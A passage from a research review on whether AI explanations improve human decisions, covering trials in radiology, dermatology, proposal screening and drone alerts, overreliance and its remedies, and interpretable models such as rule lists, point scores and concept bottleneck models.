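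The outputs also differed in length. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for output length, the length of the radiologists' answers and the time the radiologists took, the advantage over the short answer shrank to 2.5 points. When they adjusted instead for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage was 7.0 points, but the interval ran from −0.9 to 14.9.

Other checks support a benefit from the explanation itself. In a statistical model that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the short-answer group. In the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step group got 94.0% right and the short-answer group 89.6%. That difference was not significant, although the researchers note that this comparison drops the cases in which the AI's help mattered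 most.

The short answers sometimes included reasons as well as a diagnosis. In the published example, a woman has a mass in an eye that has been blind for years, and widespread tumours elsewhere. The short answer mentions most of these findings before naming the cancer. The trial therefore mostly compared brief reasons with detailed ones.

Spitzer and colleagues' figures do not clearly support their suggestion that detailed steps help radiologists notice when the AI is wrong. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the step-by-step explanation and 30.6% with the short answer. With the list of five, they did so in 80.0% of cases. The researchers suspect that a list seems to cover every possibility, so readers stop looking for others.

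The two trials conflict less than they first appear to. Written explanations had no clear effect on physicians' accuracy in the skin trial, and in the radiology trial the best estimate of the effect is positive but shrinks under some of the adjustments. The explanations also differed, because GPT-4 gave the steps to its own diagnosis while GPT-4V justified another model's prediction.

### Text, heatmaps and both together

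Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) directly compared the two common formats, heatmaps and text, in *Fool Me Once?*. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four versions of the AI's advice: no explanation, a Grad-CAM heatmap, a short text, or both. The AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, for each X-ray and was right 70% of the time.

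Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four versions. But when the AI was wrong, participants with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Participants still liked the text best and the heatmaps least, and thought the AI was less accurate with heatmaps than with text, although the model was the same.

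Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was medically correct. Medical correctness is separate from faithfulness, since an explanation can describe the patient's lungs accurately without describing what the model did. Kayser and colleagues used the ratings to sort the cases into four kinds.

| | Explanation mostly incorrect | Explanation mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| **AI wrong** | Helps reveal the error | Misleads |
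| **AI right** | Confuses | Supports the right answer |

Participants did best when a correct diagnosis came with a good explanation or a wrong diagnosis came with a poor one. In those cases, text and a heatmap together raised accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation, 7.1 over text alone and 4.5 over a heatmap alone. In the other cases, participants generally did better without an explanation.

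An operator can't choose to see only the helpful explanations, because she would already have to know whether the AI was right. A developer can try to build a system whose explanations get visibly worse when its diagnosis is wrong, but fluent text makes this harder. When the diagnosis was wrong but the text was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation.

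Participants also took longer when they had explanations. They spent an average of 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without one, 39.6 with a heatmap and 42.8 with text. Over 100 X-rays, text explanations would add more than 11 minutes to a clinician's day.

Heatmaps also had only a modest effect in the experiment with deliberately biased models. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) re-analysed an earlier experiment and found that dermatologists did no better with advice and an explanation than with advice alone.

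### Screening proposals

Researchers tested written explanations on real submissions to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 other screeners judged 48 entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw the model's reasons.

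Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions by people screening early-stage innovations. Screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, particularly when it recommended rejection. Those who saw the AI's reasons complied more than those who saw only its recommendation, but their decisions were no better.

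In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the 2026 version's finding that recommendations alone improved decisions, but recommendations with written reasons did not. People who read the reasons rejected more entries that an independent expert panel wanted to keep.

"Better" here means closer to the panel's opinion, because nobody yet knows which of these projects would have succeeded. A screener who disagreed with both the AI and the panel might have spotted something they missed. Rejecting an entry at this stage usually ends its chances, but later judges can still reject a weak entry that gets through. An explanation that mainly makes people more willing to reject entries is therefore risky in a first round of screening, though it might suit a fraud check, where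 a false alarm does little harm.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, found similar effects for experts and other screeners, so expertise offered little protection.

### Drone alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a model that looks for cyberattacks on drones. The model combines a drone's network traffic with its flight data, which makes its alerts hard to check by eye. After an incident, an operator has to decide whether the alert was right.

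The 57 participants each judged the same 20 alerts. The model had classified 14 of them correctly and six incorrectly. One group saw only the model's verdict. A second had a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could ask a chatbot for the same information. Participants answered before and after using their version of the system, so the researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR, the two measures of appropriate reliance.

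| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to right advice (RAIR) | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer against wrong advice (RSR) | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Right decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

The dashboard raised accuracy by 12 points and the chatbot by 9, which is one of the best results for explanations if judged by accuracy alone. But the explanations mainly made people more likely to accept the verdicts, and those with the chatbot almost stopped defending their own right answers. Accepting every verdict without reading anything would have scored 14 out of 20, or 70%. The dashboard group scored 4 points higher than that, a small margin for a group of 19 people.

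Participants rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.1 versus 3.9). Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's smooth summaries discouraged people from looking at the underlying data, which the dashboard showed them.

### DARPA's lessons

The largest body of user studies comes from DARPA's explainable AI programme. Turek reports that about 10,800 participants took part unsupervised, for instance through an online marketplace for small tasks, and about 1,900 did so with a researcher's guidance. His slides list the main lessons without effect sizes and cite a report from May 2019, about two years before the research ended.

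One lesson is that users prefer systems that explain their decisions. Another is that explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them. Explanations can also hurt performance if they take too much mental effort to interpret. These lessons fit the later trials fairly well, though Kayser's participants showed that a preference for explanations is weak evidence that they help.

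Turek also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, but later experiments mostly contradict this. The public in the skin trial, the doctors and students who saw text, and the participants who judged drone alerts all did worse on wrong advice when it came with an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw a prediction first and its explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81% to 62.04%. These estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference in the explanations' effect between wrong and right predictions, but they don't support Turek's claim.

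One of the programme's studies shows that an explanation can help people predict a model's answers without improving their own decisions. Researchers from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists X-rays that a program had chosen to teach them how a model detects collapsed lungs. The radiologists became better at predicting the model's answer than at recognising a collapsed lung. Predicting the answer is useful for testing the model, but treating a patient requires the right diagnosis.

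### How many were working operators?

The table compares each group's accuracy with explanations to its accuracy with advice alone or, for the radiologists, with the short answer.

| Task | Participants | Professionals in the field | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or mole | 623 members of the public | None | +2.9 points (written), possibly chance |
| Skin disease | 153 primary care physicians | All | −8.1 points (written), possibly chance |
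| Radiology cases | 101 radiologists | All | +7.2 points (step by step) |
| Chest X-rays | 85 doctors and medical students | Some | No significant difference |
| MIT Solve entries | 228 screeners | 72 experts | No improvement |
| Drone alerts | 57 people with experience of AI | Not required | +12 points (dashboard), +9 points (chatbot) |

Only the physician and radiologist samples, 254 people in all, consisted entirely of working professionals, and their results point in opposite directions. The drone study required experience with AI or machine learning but not with drones or network security, so it shows little about how a trained drone crew or security analyst would behave. None of these trials tested air traffic controllers or serving military staff.

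Almost all the participants also worked on test cases, where a mistake harmed nobody. The MIT Solve entries were real, and DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field study at a large fashion company. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* found that employees can make worse decisions with an algorithm they can interpret than with one they can't. The study compared two algorithms instead of adding explanations to one, but it suggests that results from online experiments may not carry over to a workplace.

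### What separates the good results from the bad

Expertise seems to help people resist wrong advice, but not reliably. Xu's physicians resisted it better than the public did, on a different task. Kayser's participants had medical training but still followed wrong advice more often when it came with text, and the MIT Solve experts were no more resistant than other screeners. Resistance probably depends on whether a person can solve the particular case herself. A general doctor who has rarely seen a condition may read a paragraph about it in some ways as a layperson would.

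How much explanations help depends on the difficulty of the task. They can add little if people already do well without them. If people can barely do the task, almost any advice helps, but they can't tell good advice from bad. In one experiment re-analysed in *Beyond AI advice*, people had to distinguish genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. On their own they were right 51.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

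*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by whether they give people information about the right answer that they weren't already using. In its re-analysis of a task where people tried to spot deceptive text, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In another task, participants judged whether a text was positive or negative, which most people can do by reading it. The explanations gave them little information they lacked, and their decisions barely improved. The paper suggests that developers first test people without explanations, find out what information they miss, and then choose explanations that supply it.

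The AI's error rate also matters because it determines whether extra compliance raises or lowers accuracy. Many trials use an AI that is more accurate than the participants, so greater compliance can look like better judgment. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists. A stricter test is whether people given explanations do better than both the AI alone and people given advice without explanations. The drone dashboard came closest to passing this test, but its advantage over the AI was small.

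Explanations should help more when the reader can check them. For the woman with the eye tumour, GPT-4's step-by-step explanation cited her years of blindness as a sign that the cancer had started in her eye. A radiologist could find the blindness in the case description within seconds and use her training to judge whether the inference made sense. A layperson told that one half of a mole doesn't match the other has to judge a blurry outline, and a screener told that a project is unlikely to grow can't check that claim at all.

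Checking the facts in an explanation doesn't always expose a wrong diagnosis. In Kayser's trial, the text that misled people most was largely correct medically but accompanied the wrong diagnosis. A clinician may confirm that an X-ray shows a cloudy patch in the lower right lung, as the text states, and accept "pneumonia" although the patch is fluid. She needs to know whether the evidence favours pneumonia over the alternatives, which a list of true statements about the X-ray may not show.

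## Why do people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation, and what reduces this?

Accepting a model's wrong advice is called overreliance, and researchers disagree about why explanations so often fail to prevent it. A clinician might read an explanation and accept "pneumonia" because the text describes a real patch in the lung, but many people may not read the explanation at all. Others may take it as a sign that the model is competent, or decide that checking isn't worth the effort. The explanation may also give them no way to check the answer.

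### Skipping the explanation

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw which features had influenced it, shown as highlighting in the student's record, a bar chart or a text.

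In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation. But the hidden instruction came with the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so they had little reason to read on. People generally spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it agreed with them. The researchers also concede that they hid the instruction too well.

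When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of the cases where the AI was right (the RAIR) and 34% of those where it was wrong, keeping their own answer in the other 66% (the RSR).

Spending longer on an explanation didn't reliably help. People spent about four times as long on a suggestion with a written explanation as on one without. Among participants with no experience of AI, those who saw explanations switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong, so the explanations persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Participants with experience of AI were better at telling the two apart, switching 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong, though the researchers did not formally test these subgroup differences.

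### Reasons as a sign of competence

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely weigh each explanation on its merits. The mere presence of an explanation improves that impression, which would explain why advice with an explanation can mislead people more than the same advice alone.

*The effects of explanations on automation bias* (Vered, Livni and colleagues, 2023) found that in a game and a simulated radiology task, explanations did not reduce overreliance and sometimes increased it, but people finished sooner. This fits the account above, because people using the explanations to check the advice would probably have taken longer.

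### When checking isn't worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against what they stand to gain. Across five experiments, 731 online workers had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the experiments the AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Its explanation was a highlighted line showing its route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

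| What the researchers changed | How often people accepted a wrong exit |
|---|---|
| Added the highlighted route to small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Added the highlighted route to large mazes | Less often |
| Replaced the highlighted route with written directions ("left, up, right...") | More often, about the same as with no explanation |
| Coloured the route blue after it crossed a wall | Never, among 15 people |
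| Raised the bonus for a right answer from $0.01 to $0.50 | Less often |

A small maze is easy to solve without help, so a route drawn on it saves little work. In a large maze of 2,500 squares, following the drawn route is much quicker than searching all the squares. Written directions save much less work, because the reader has to trace them onto the maze step by step.

The effect of the bonus makes sense when the bonus is converted into time. Suppose the AI is wrong on one maze in five and checking always leads to the right answer. Checking would then add an average of 10 cents per maze to a participant's earnings with the high bonus and 0.2 cents with the low one. The standard pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute, so checking would be worth 30 seconds of a participant's time with the high bonus but only 0.6 seconds with the low one.

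In the last experiment, 76 people could give up some of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

These results count somewhat against the idea that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. If the mere presence of an explanation were enough, people should have accepted more wrong exits with the written directions than with the bare suggestion. But Vasconcelos and colleagues had tried to limit people's trust in the AI, for instance by never describing it in human terms, so the effect might still appear with ordinary products.

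The highlighted routes were also ideal explanations because they always exposed the AI's mistake. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos says that developers have few techniques that make checking an AI's answer much easier than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that cannot settle the answer

Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A route drawn through a maze does this almost perfectly. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right, however the AI found it. If the line crosses a wall, that route fails, but another route to the same exit might still work.

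A heatmap on an X-ray can't confirm or rule out a diagnosis. If it highlights a cloudy patch, the clinician could already see the patch, and it may be pneumonia or fluid. If it highlights the scanner's marker, she has good reason to distrust the model, but the patient may still have pneumonia, so she has to make the diagnosis from scratch. A bonus or an extra ten minutes might lead her to study the heatmap more carefully, but wouldn't provide the missing evidence.

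An answer that people can verify is useful even if it comes from a poor model. Suppose a person can always tell whether the AI is right, and solves the problem herself when it isn't. Together they get

accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the AI's accuracy and h is the person's. In Fok and Weld's example, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80% to 82%. This is complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

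Fok and Weld looked for complementary performance in 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that in five of them, the explanations let people verify the AI's advice, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three, people did as well with just the AI's advice and confidence score. The difference is large, but it rests on five results and on Fok and Weld's own judgment of which explanations allowed verification.

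Explanations can also help without proving that the answer is correct. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* reports that feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while examples improved people's decisions and contributed to complementary performance. The similar meals in the fat-content experiment had a comparable advantage. Examples may help because people can apply their own judgment to them. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verifiability as a matter of degree.

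Their argument implies that faithfulness matters less for a single decision. A justification the AI invented afterwards is good enough if the reader can confirm it, while a faithful list of the model's weights may not help the reader confirm anything. Faithfulness matters more to a developer looking for faults in the model.

Fok and Weld also doubt that accepting wrong advice is always a mistake. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, she should follow the AI when unsure, even though it will on rare occasions be wrong. Fok and Weld would judge people by whether they follow their own judgment or the AI's advice according to which is more likely to be right. By this standard, some of the overreliance in trials is sensible. For instance, the members of the public who judged photographs of moles would have done better by always copying the AI.

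### When the advice is right and the reasons are wrong

Incorrect explanations can also do harm when the advice is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled* (2025), a study led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues asked 160 people to tell Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings apart. Participants classified six pictures alone, 12 with one of four kinds of support, and six more alone. They then described each style in their own words. The advice, from OpenAI's GPT-4o, was always correct. For one group, the researchers had GPT-4o write incorrect explanations, which pointed to features visible in the picture but did not fit the building's style.

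| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2 |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4 |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0 |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6 |

While the AI was available, people given incorrect explanations did significantly worse than those given correct ones, although everyone who received advice could have scored 100% by copying it. Once the AI was no longer available, the incorrect-explanation group's accuracy was not significantly lower than any other group's, and it was about 11 percentage points higher than at the start. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that incorrect explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone.

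People who had read incorrect explanations still understood the styles less well after the AI was gone. They described the styles significantly worse than people who had received only advice. The study took about 15 minutes on average, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. An operator who reads incorrect explanations might keep giving right answers for some time while learning wrong reasons for them, and then fail on an unusual case.

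### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, software can make skipping harder, which designers call cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs on 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one design, participants chose before seeing the AI's advice and could then change their answer. In another they waited 30 seconds for the advice, and in the third they had to click a button to see it. The AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of cases. The three designs gave similar results, so the table combines them.

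| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all cases | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, though they still did much worse on those cases than people without AI. It did not noticeably raise overall accuracy, apparently because people also followed less of the good advice. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with forcing. On these rough figures, forcing improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

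Participants found the forcing designs more complex. As in the fat-content experiment, preferences were a poor guide to performance, because participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. The forcing designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to those who don't. A 30-second wait before each of 100 X-rays would add 50 minutes, although a clinician could use the time to read the image.

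The dermatology trial also supports deciding first, since showing the AI's advice first worsened people's errors when the advice was wrong. But deciding first can also make people stubborn. The longer Spillner's participants had spent on their own answer, the less likely they were to switch. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who decided first used an AI's advice less, even though it was more accurate than they were.

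### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed leaving out the recommendation. In this approach, called evaluative AI, a clinician would choose a diagnosis to consider, and the program would show her the evidence for and against it instead of reporting "pneumonia, 87%". She could then do the same for the alternatives. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be best where people make large numbers of decisions.

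Le and colleagues built a version that measures how strongly each piece of evidence x supports a hypothesis h:

weight of evidence = log [P(x given h) / P(x given not h)]

Suppose a cloudy patch appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without. The patch has a weight of ln(0.8/0.2), or about +1.4, and the positive sign means it favours pneumonia. The absence of a patch has a weight of about −1.4. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the program can add their weights.

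In experiments, people judged whether a house's price was low, medium or high. Some saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence about it, while others saw the evidence about all three prices and no recommendation. The second group made better decisions and accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes, but rejected slightly more of its correct judgments.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In it, 375 people estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The Brier score is the average squared gap between these estimates and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. People with evaluative AI scored 0.230, those with only a recommendation 0.173 and those without AI 0.200. These differences could be due to chance. People with evaluative AI also took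 about 52 seconds per case, compared with 41 for those with only a recommendation.

Differences in design may explain part of the disagreement. Le and colleagues displayed some of the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's participants had to click to see any, and only 62.6% of them opened all of it. Kornowicz's AI was also not much better than the participants. Neither experiment tested professionals, although Miller intended the approach for fairly rare, high-stakes decisions, which usually require expertise.

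### Explaining the likely mistake

Another remedy is to keep the recommendation but change what the explanation covers. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who asks "Why pneumonia?" usually means "Why pneumonia rather than what I had in mind?" An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pneumonia, while a contrastive one covers only what separates it from the alternative the person had in mind, such as fluid.

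The software has to identify which alternative the person has in mind. In one system, a model chooses the recommendation and a second model predicts what an average person would choose. The program finds where the two choices differ, and a language model turns those differences into a short explanation.

In one experiment, 628 people had to choose suitable exercises. People who saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the one they were predicted to make, became better at the task without AI than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with AI were no less accurate. Asking people for their own choice first, instead of predicting it, made no significant difference to learning or accuracy, but it left them feeling less competent and less in control. Explanations that used a randomly chosen alternative seemed to teach people less than those that used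 a predicted one, though the evidence was weak.

The experiment measured only short-term learning. Better skills should help people notice wrong advice, but this result doesn't show that they reject more of it. Developers also have to build and maintain a model of their users' likely mistakes, and a prediction about the average person may not fit a specialist.

### After-Action Review for AI

*From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) proposes a different remedy, which grew out of an attempt to find the best kind of explanation. In a DARPA-funded experiment, 124 people watched an AI play a simple strategy game, controlling a tank and choosing which of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the AI's choice and then saw what it did. One group got no explanation. The other groups got saliency maps, bars showing the rewards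 the AI expected from each choice, or both.

No kind of explanation was clearly best. People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars described the AI's reasoning better than those who saw neither. Reward bars helped people predict the AI's choices more than saliency maps did, but the results varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group seemed to improve with practice.

Dodge and colleagues next built an AI that plans by looking ahead, so that people could inspect the future moves it had considered. In a study of 22 people, those who could see these plans made 48 comments that used the explanations, compared with 20 from those who could not. But participants also had to work out for themselves how to go about assessing an AI. The researchers therefore gave them a procedure adapted from the After-Action Review, which the US Army devised in the mid-1970s. A facilitator runs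 the review, and one or more assessors judge the AI:

1. The facilitator explains the task, such as the rules of the game.
2. The facilitator explains what the AI is trying to achieve.
3. Before a decision, they establish what should happen. In the studies, assessors wrote down their own expectation.
4. The assessor watches and describes what actually happened.
5. The assessor uses the explanation to work out why it happened.
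6. The assessor records what this decision has taught her, such as a change that would improve the AI.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for each decision under review, the assessor draws general lessons from all of them.

Writing down an expectation first works much like a forcing measure, because the assessor can't simply go along with whatever the AI does.

In the final test, people who knew strategy games but not AI looked for ten flaws in the AI's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure submitted an average of 13.2 reports each, compared with 6.3 for those who didn't. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports described real flaws. Everyone had the same explanations, so the test shows the value of the procedure but not of the explanations themselves.

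This kind of review suits training and acceptance tests, in which a buyer tries out a system before putting it into service. A drone crew could replay a simulated mission, stop before each turn and write down what the drone should do. A clinician with a patient waiting has no time for this, and she can't complete step 4 because she doesn't yet know whether the diagnosis was right. An hour of checking is also rarely worthwhile for one X-ray, but a crew that spends an hour finding a flaw before the drone enters service could prevent the same mistake on hundreds of flights.

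## Would models that people can read directly serve operators better?

Cognitive forcing, contrastive explanations and After-Action Review all keep the black-box model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models that people can read directly. Others think that operators need neither readable models nor explanations, as long as somebody has tested the model thoroughly and keeps checking it.

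### Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the black box. If the imitation always matched the black box, a bank could use the imitation instead. If it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. Rudin concludes that users can't trust the explanations, and therefore can't trust the black box either. She adds that an equally accurate readable model usually exists.

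The first step works for explanations that imitate the whole model, but not for narrower ones. For example, "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" can be exactly true of a lender's model, but a bank could not use that sentence in place of the model.

Explanations that are sometimes wrong are not necessarily untrustworthy. Doctors rely on tests that are sometimes wrong because they know roughly how often errors occur and can follow up a doubtful result. Software can catch some bad explanations by running both the black-box model and the model used to explain it on each case, then withholding the explanation when their outputs differ.

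A harder problem is that two models can give the same output for different reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only features correlated with race, such as age and criminal history, in a way a linear model can't reproduce.

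How much such errors matter depends on the user. Suppose one explanation in ten names the wrong feature, and nothing shows which one. A developer who checks ten explanations by changing the named feature and rerunning the model wastes one test. A judge sees one explanation for one defendant, usually can't rerun anything, and has a 10% chance of relying on a false reason. Rudin's conclusion is reasonable for the judge but too strong for the developer. Poor explanations alone don't give either of them reason to distrust the black box itself, since good test results can justify using it.

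Some of Rudin's other objections don't depend on faithfulness. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With five entries, only about 5% will. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, a judge could see what was missing and allow for it.

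### Rule lists and point scores

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. Rudin gives this example, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
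3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, this list is about as accurate as COMPAS. CORELS finds the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Anyone reading the list can see that it predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, even one with no prior offences. A defence lawyer could challenge that rule in court, but would have nothing as specific to challenge in COMPAS.

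A point score adds up small whole numbers. Rudin's example, from a program called RiskSLIM, predicts arrest within three years of release.

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
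| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A 24-year-old with three prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance, gets 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. If she proves that two of the arrests belong to someone else with her name, she loses a point and her risk falls to 50%. But it would also fall to 50% if she were released a day later, on her 25th birthday. Sudden jumps like this are a drawback of making a score simple enough to add up by hand.

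### Additive models

An additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and each curve f converts one feature's value into an amount to add to or subtract from the score. For a yes-or-no prediction, the usual formula then turns the score into a probability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) points out that linear models and point scores are special cases of this form.

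In an invented example, a model predicts the risk of dying from pneumonia. Its curve for age adds 0 to the risk score at 50, rises to 1.1 at 85, then falls to 0.4 at 100. A doctor who reads the curve may doubt that 100-year-olds are safer than 85-year-olds, and suspect that the data contained too few of them. She can ask the developer to keep the curve flat at 1.1 after 85. If a 100-year-old's other features and the model's constant add up to −1.5, the edit raises the score from −1.1 to −0.4 and the predicted risk from 25% to 40%. The developer doesn't have to retrain the model, and predictions for patients under 85 stay the same.

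Editing a curve doesn't remove information that other features also carry. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used survey answers from 442,067 Americans to predict who had had a heart attack. One of their models was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees and adds terms for some pairs of features. On average, the share of heart attacks it detected was 12.8 percentage points higher for men than for women. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other features partly distinguished men from women. Also adjusting the model's constant separately for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

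The researchers got almost the same result by setting separate thresholds for men and women, a method that also worked on a black-box model. With the EBM, though, they could also see which terms involved sex and keep a record of every change. Both remedies widened the gap between men and women in how often a positive result was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points.

### Concept bottleneck models

A curve for each feature makes sense for age or blood pressure, but not for a single pixel. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split an image model into two stages:

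concepts = g(image)

answer = f(concepts)

For knee X-rays, the first part of the model, g, predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, and the second part, f, uses only these to grade the arthritis. If the model mistakes a flaw in the image for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct that concept and get a new grade. The best versions had a typical error of 0.418 on the grading scale, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. In a test with 200 bird species, the best version misidentified 19.9% of the pictures, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network.

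The second stage may use more than the concepts shown on the screen. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) describes a model that predicts whether a handwritten digit is odd or even from two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The data contain no 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both is always no and can't help with the prediction. But the model expresses concepts as probabilities, and it might give "is a 4" a value of 0.02 for odd digits and 0.04 for even ones. The second stage can then use that difference to tell odd from even. Researchers call this leakage. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model was highly accurate on tasks where the concepts were uninformative by design. When the researchers rounded the concepts to yes or no, its accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected with uninformative concepts.

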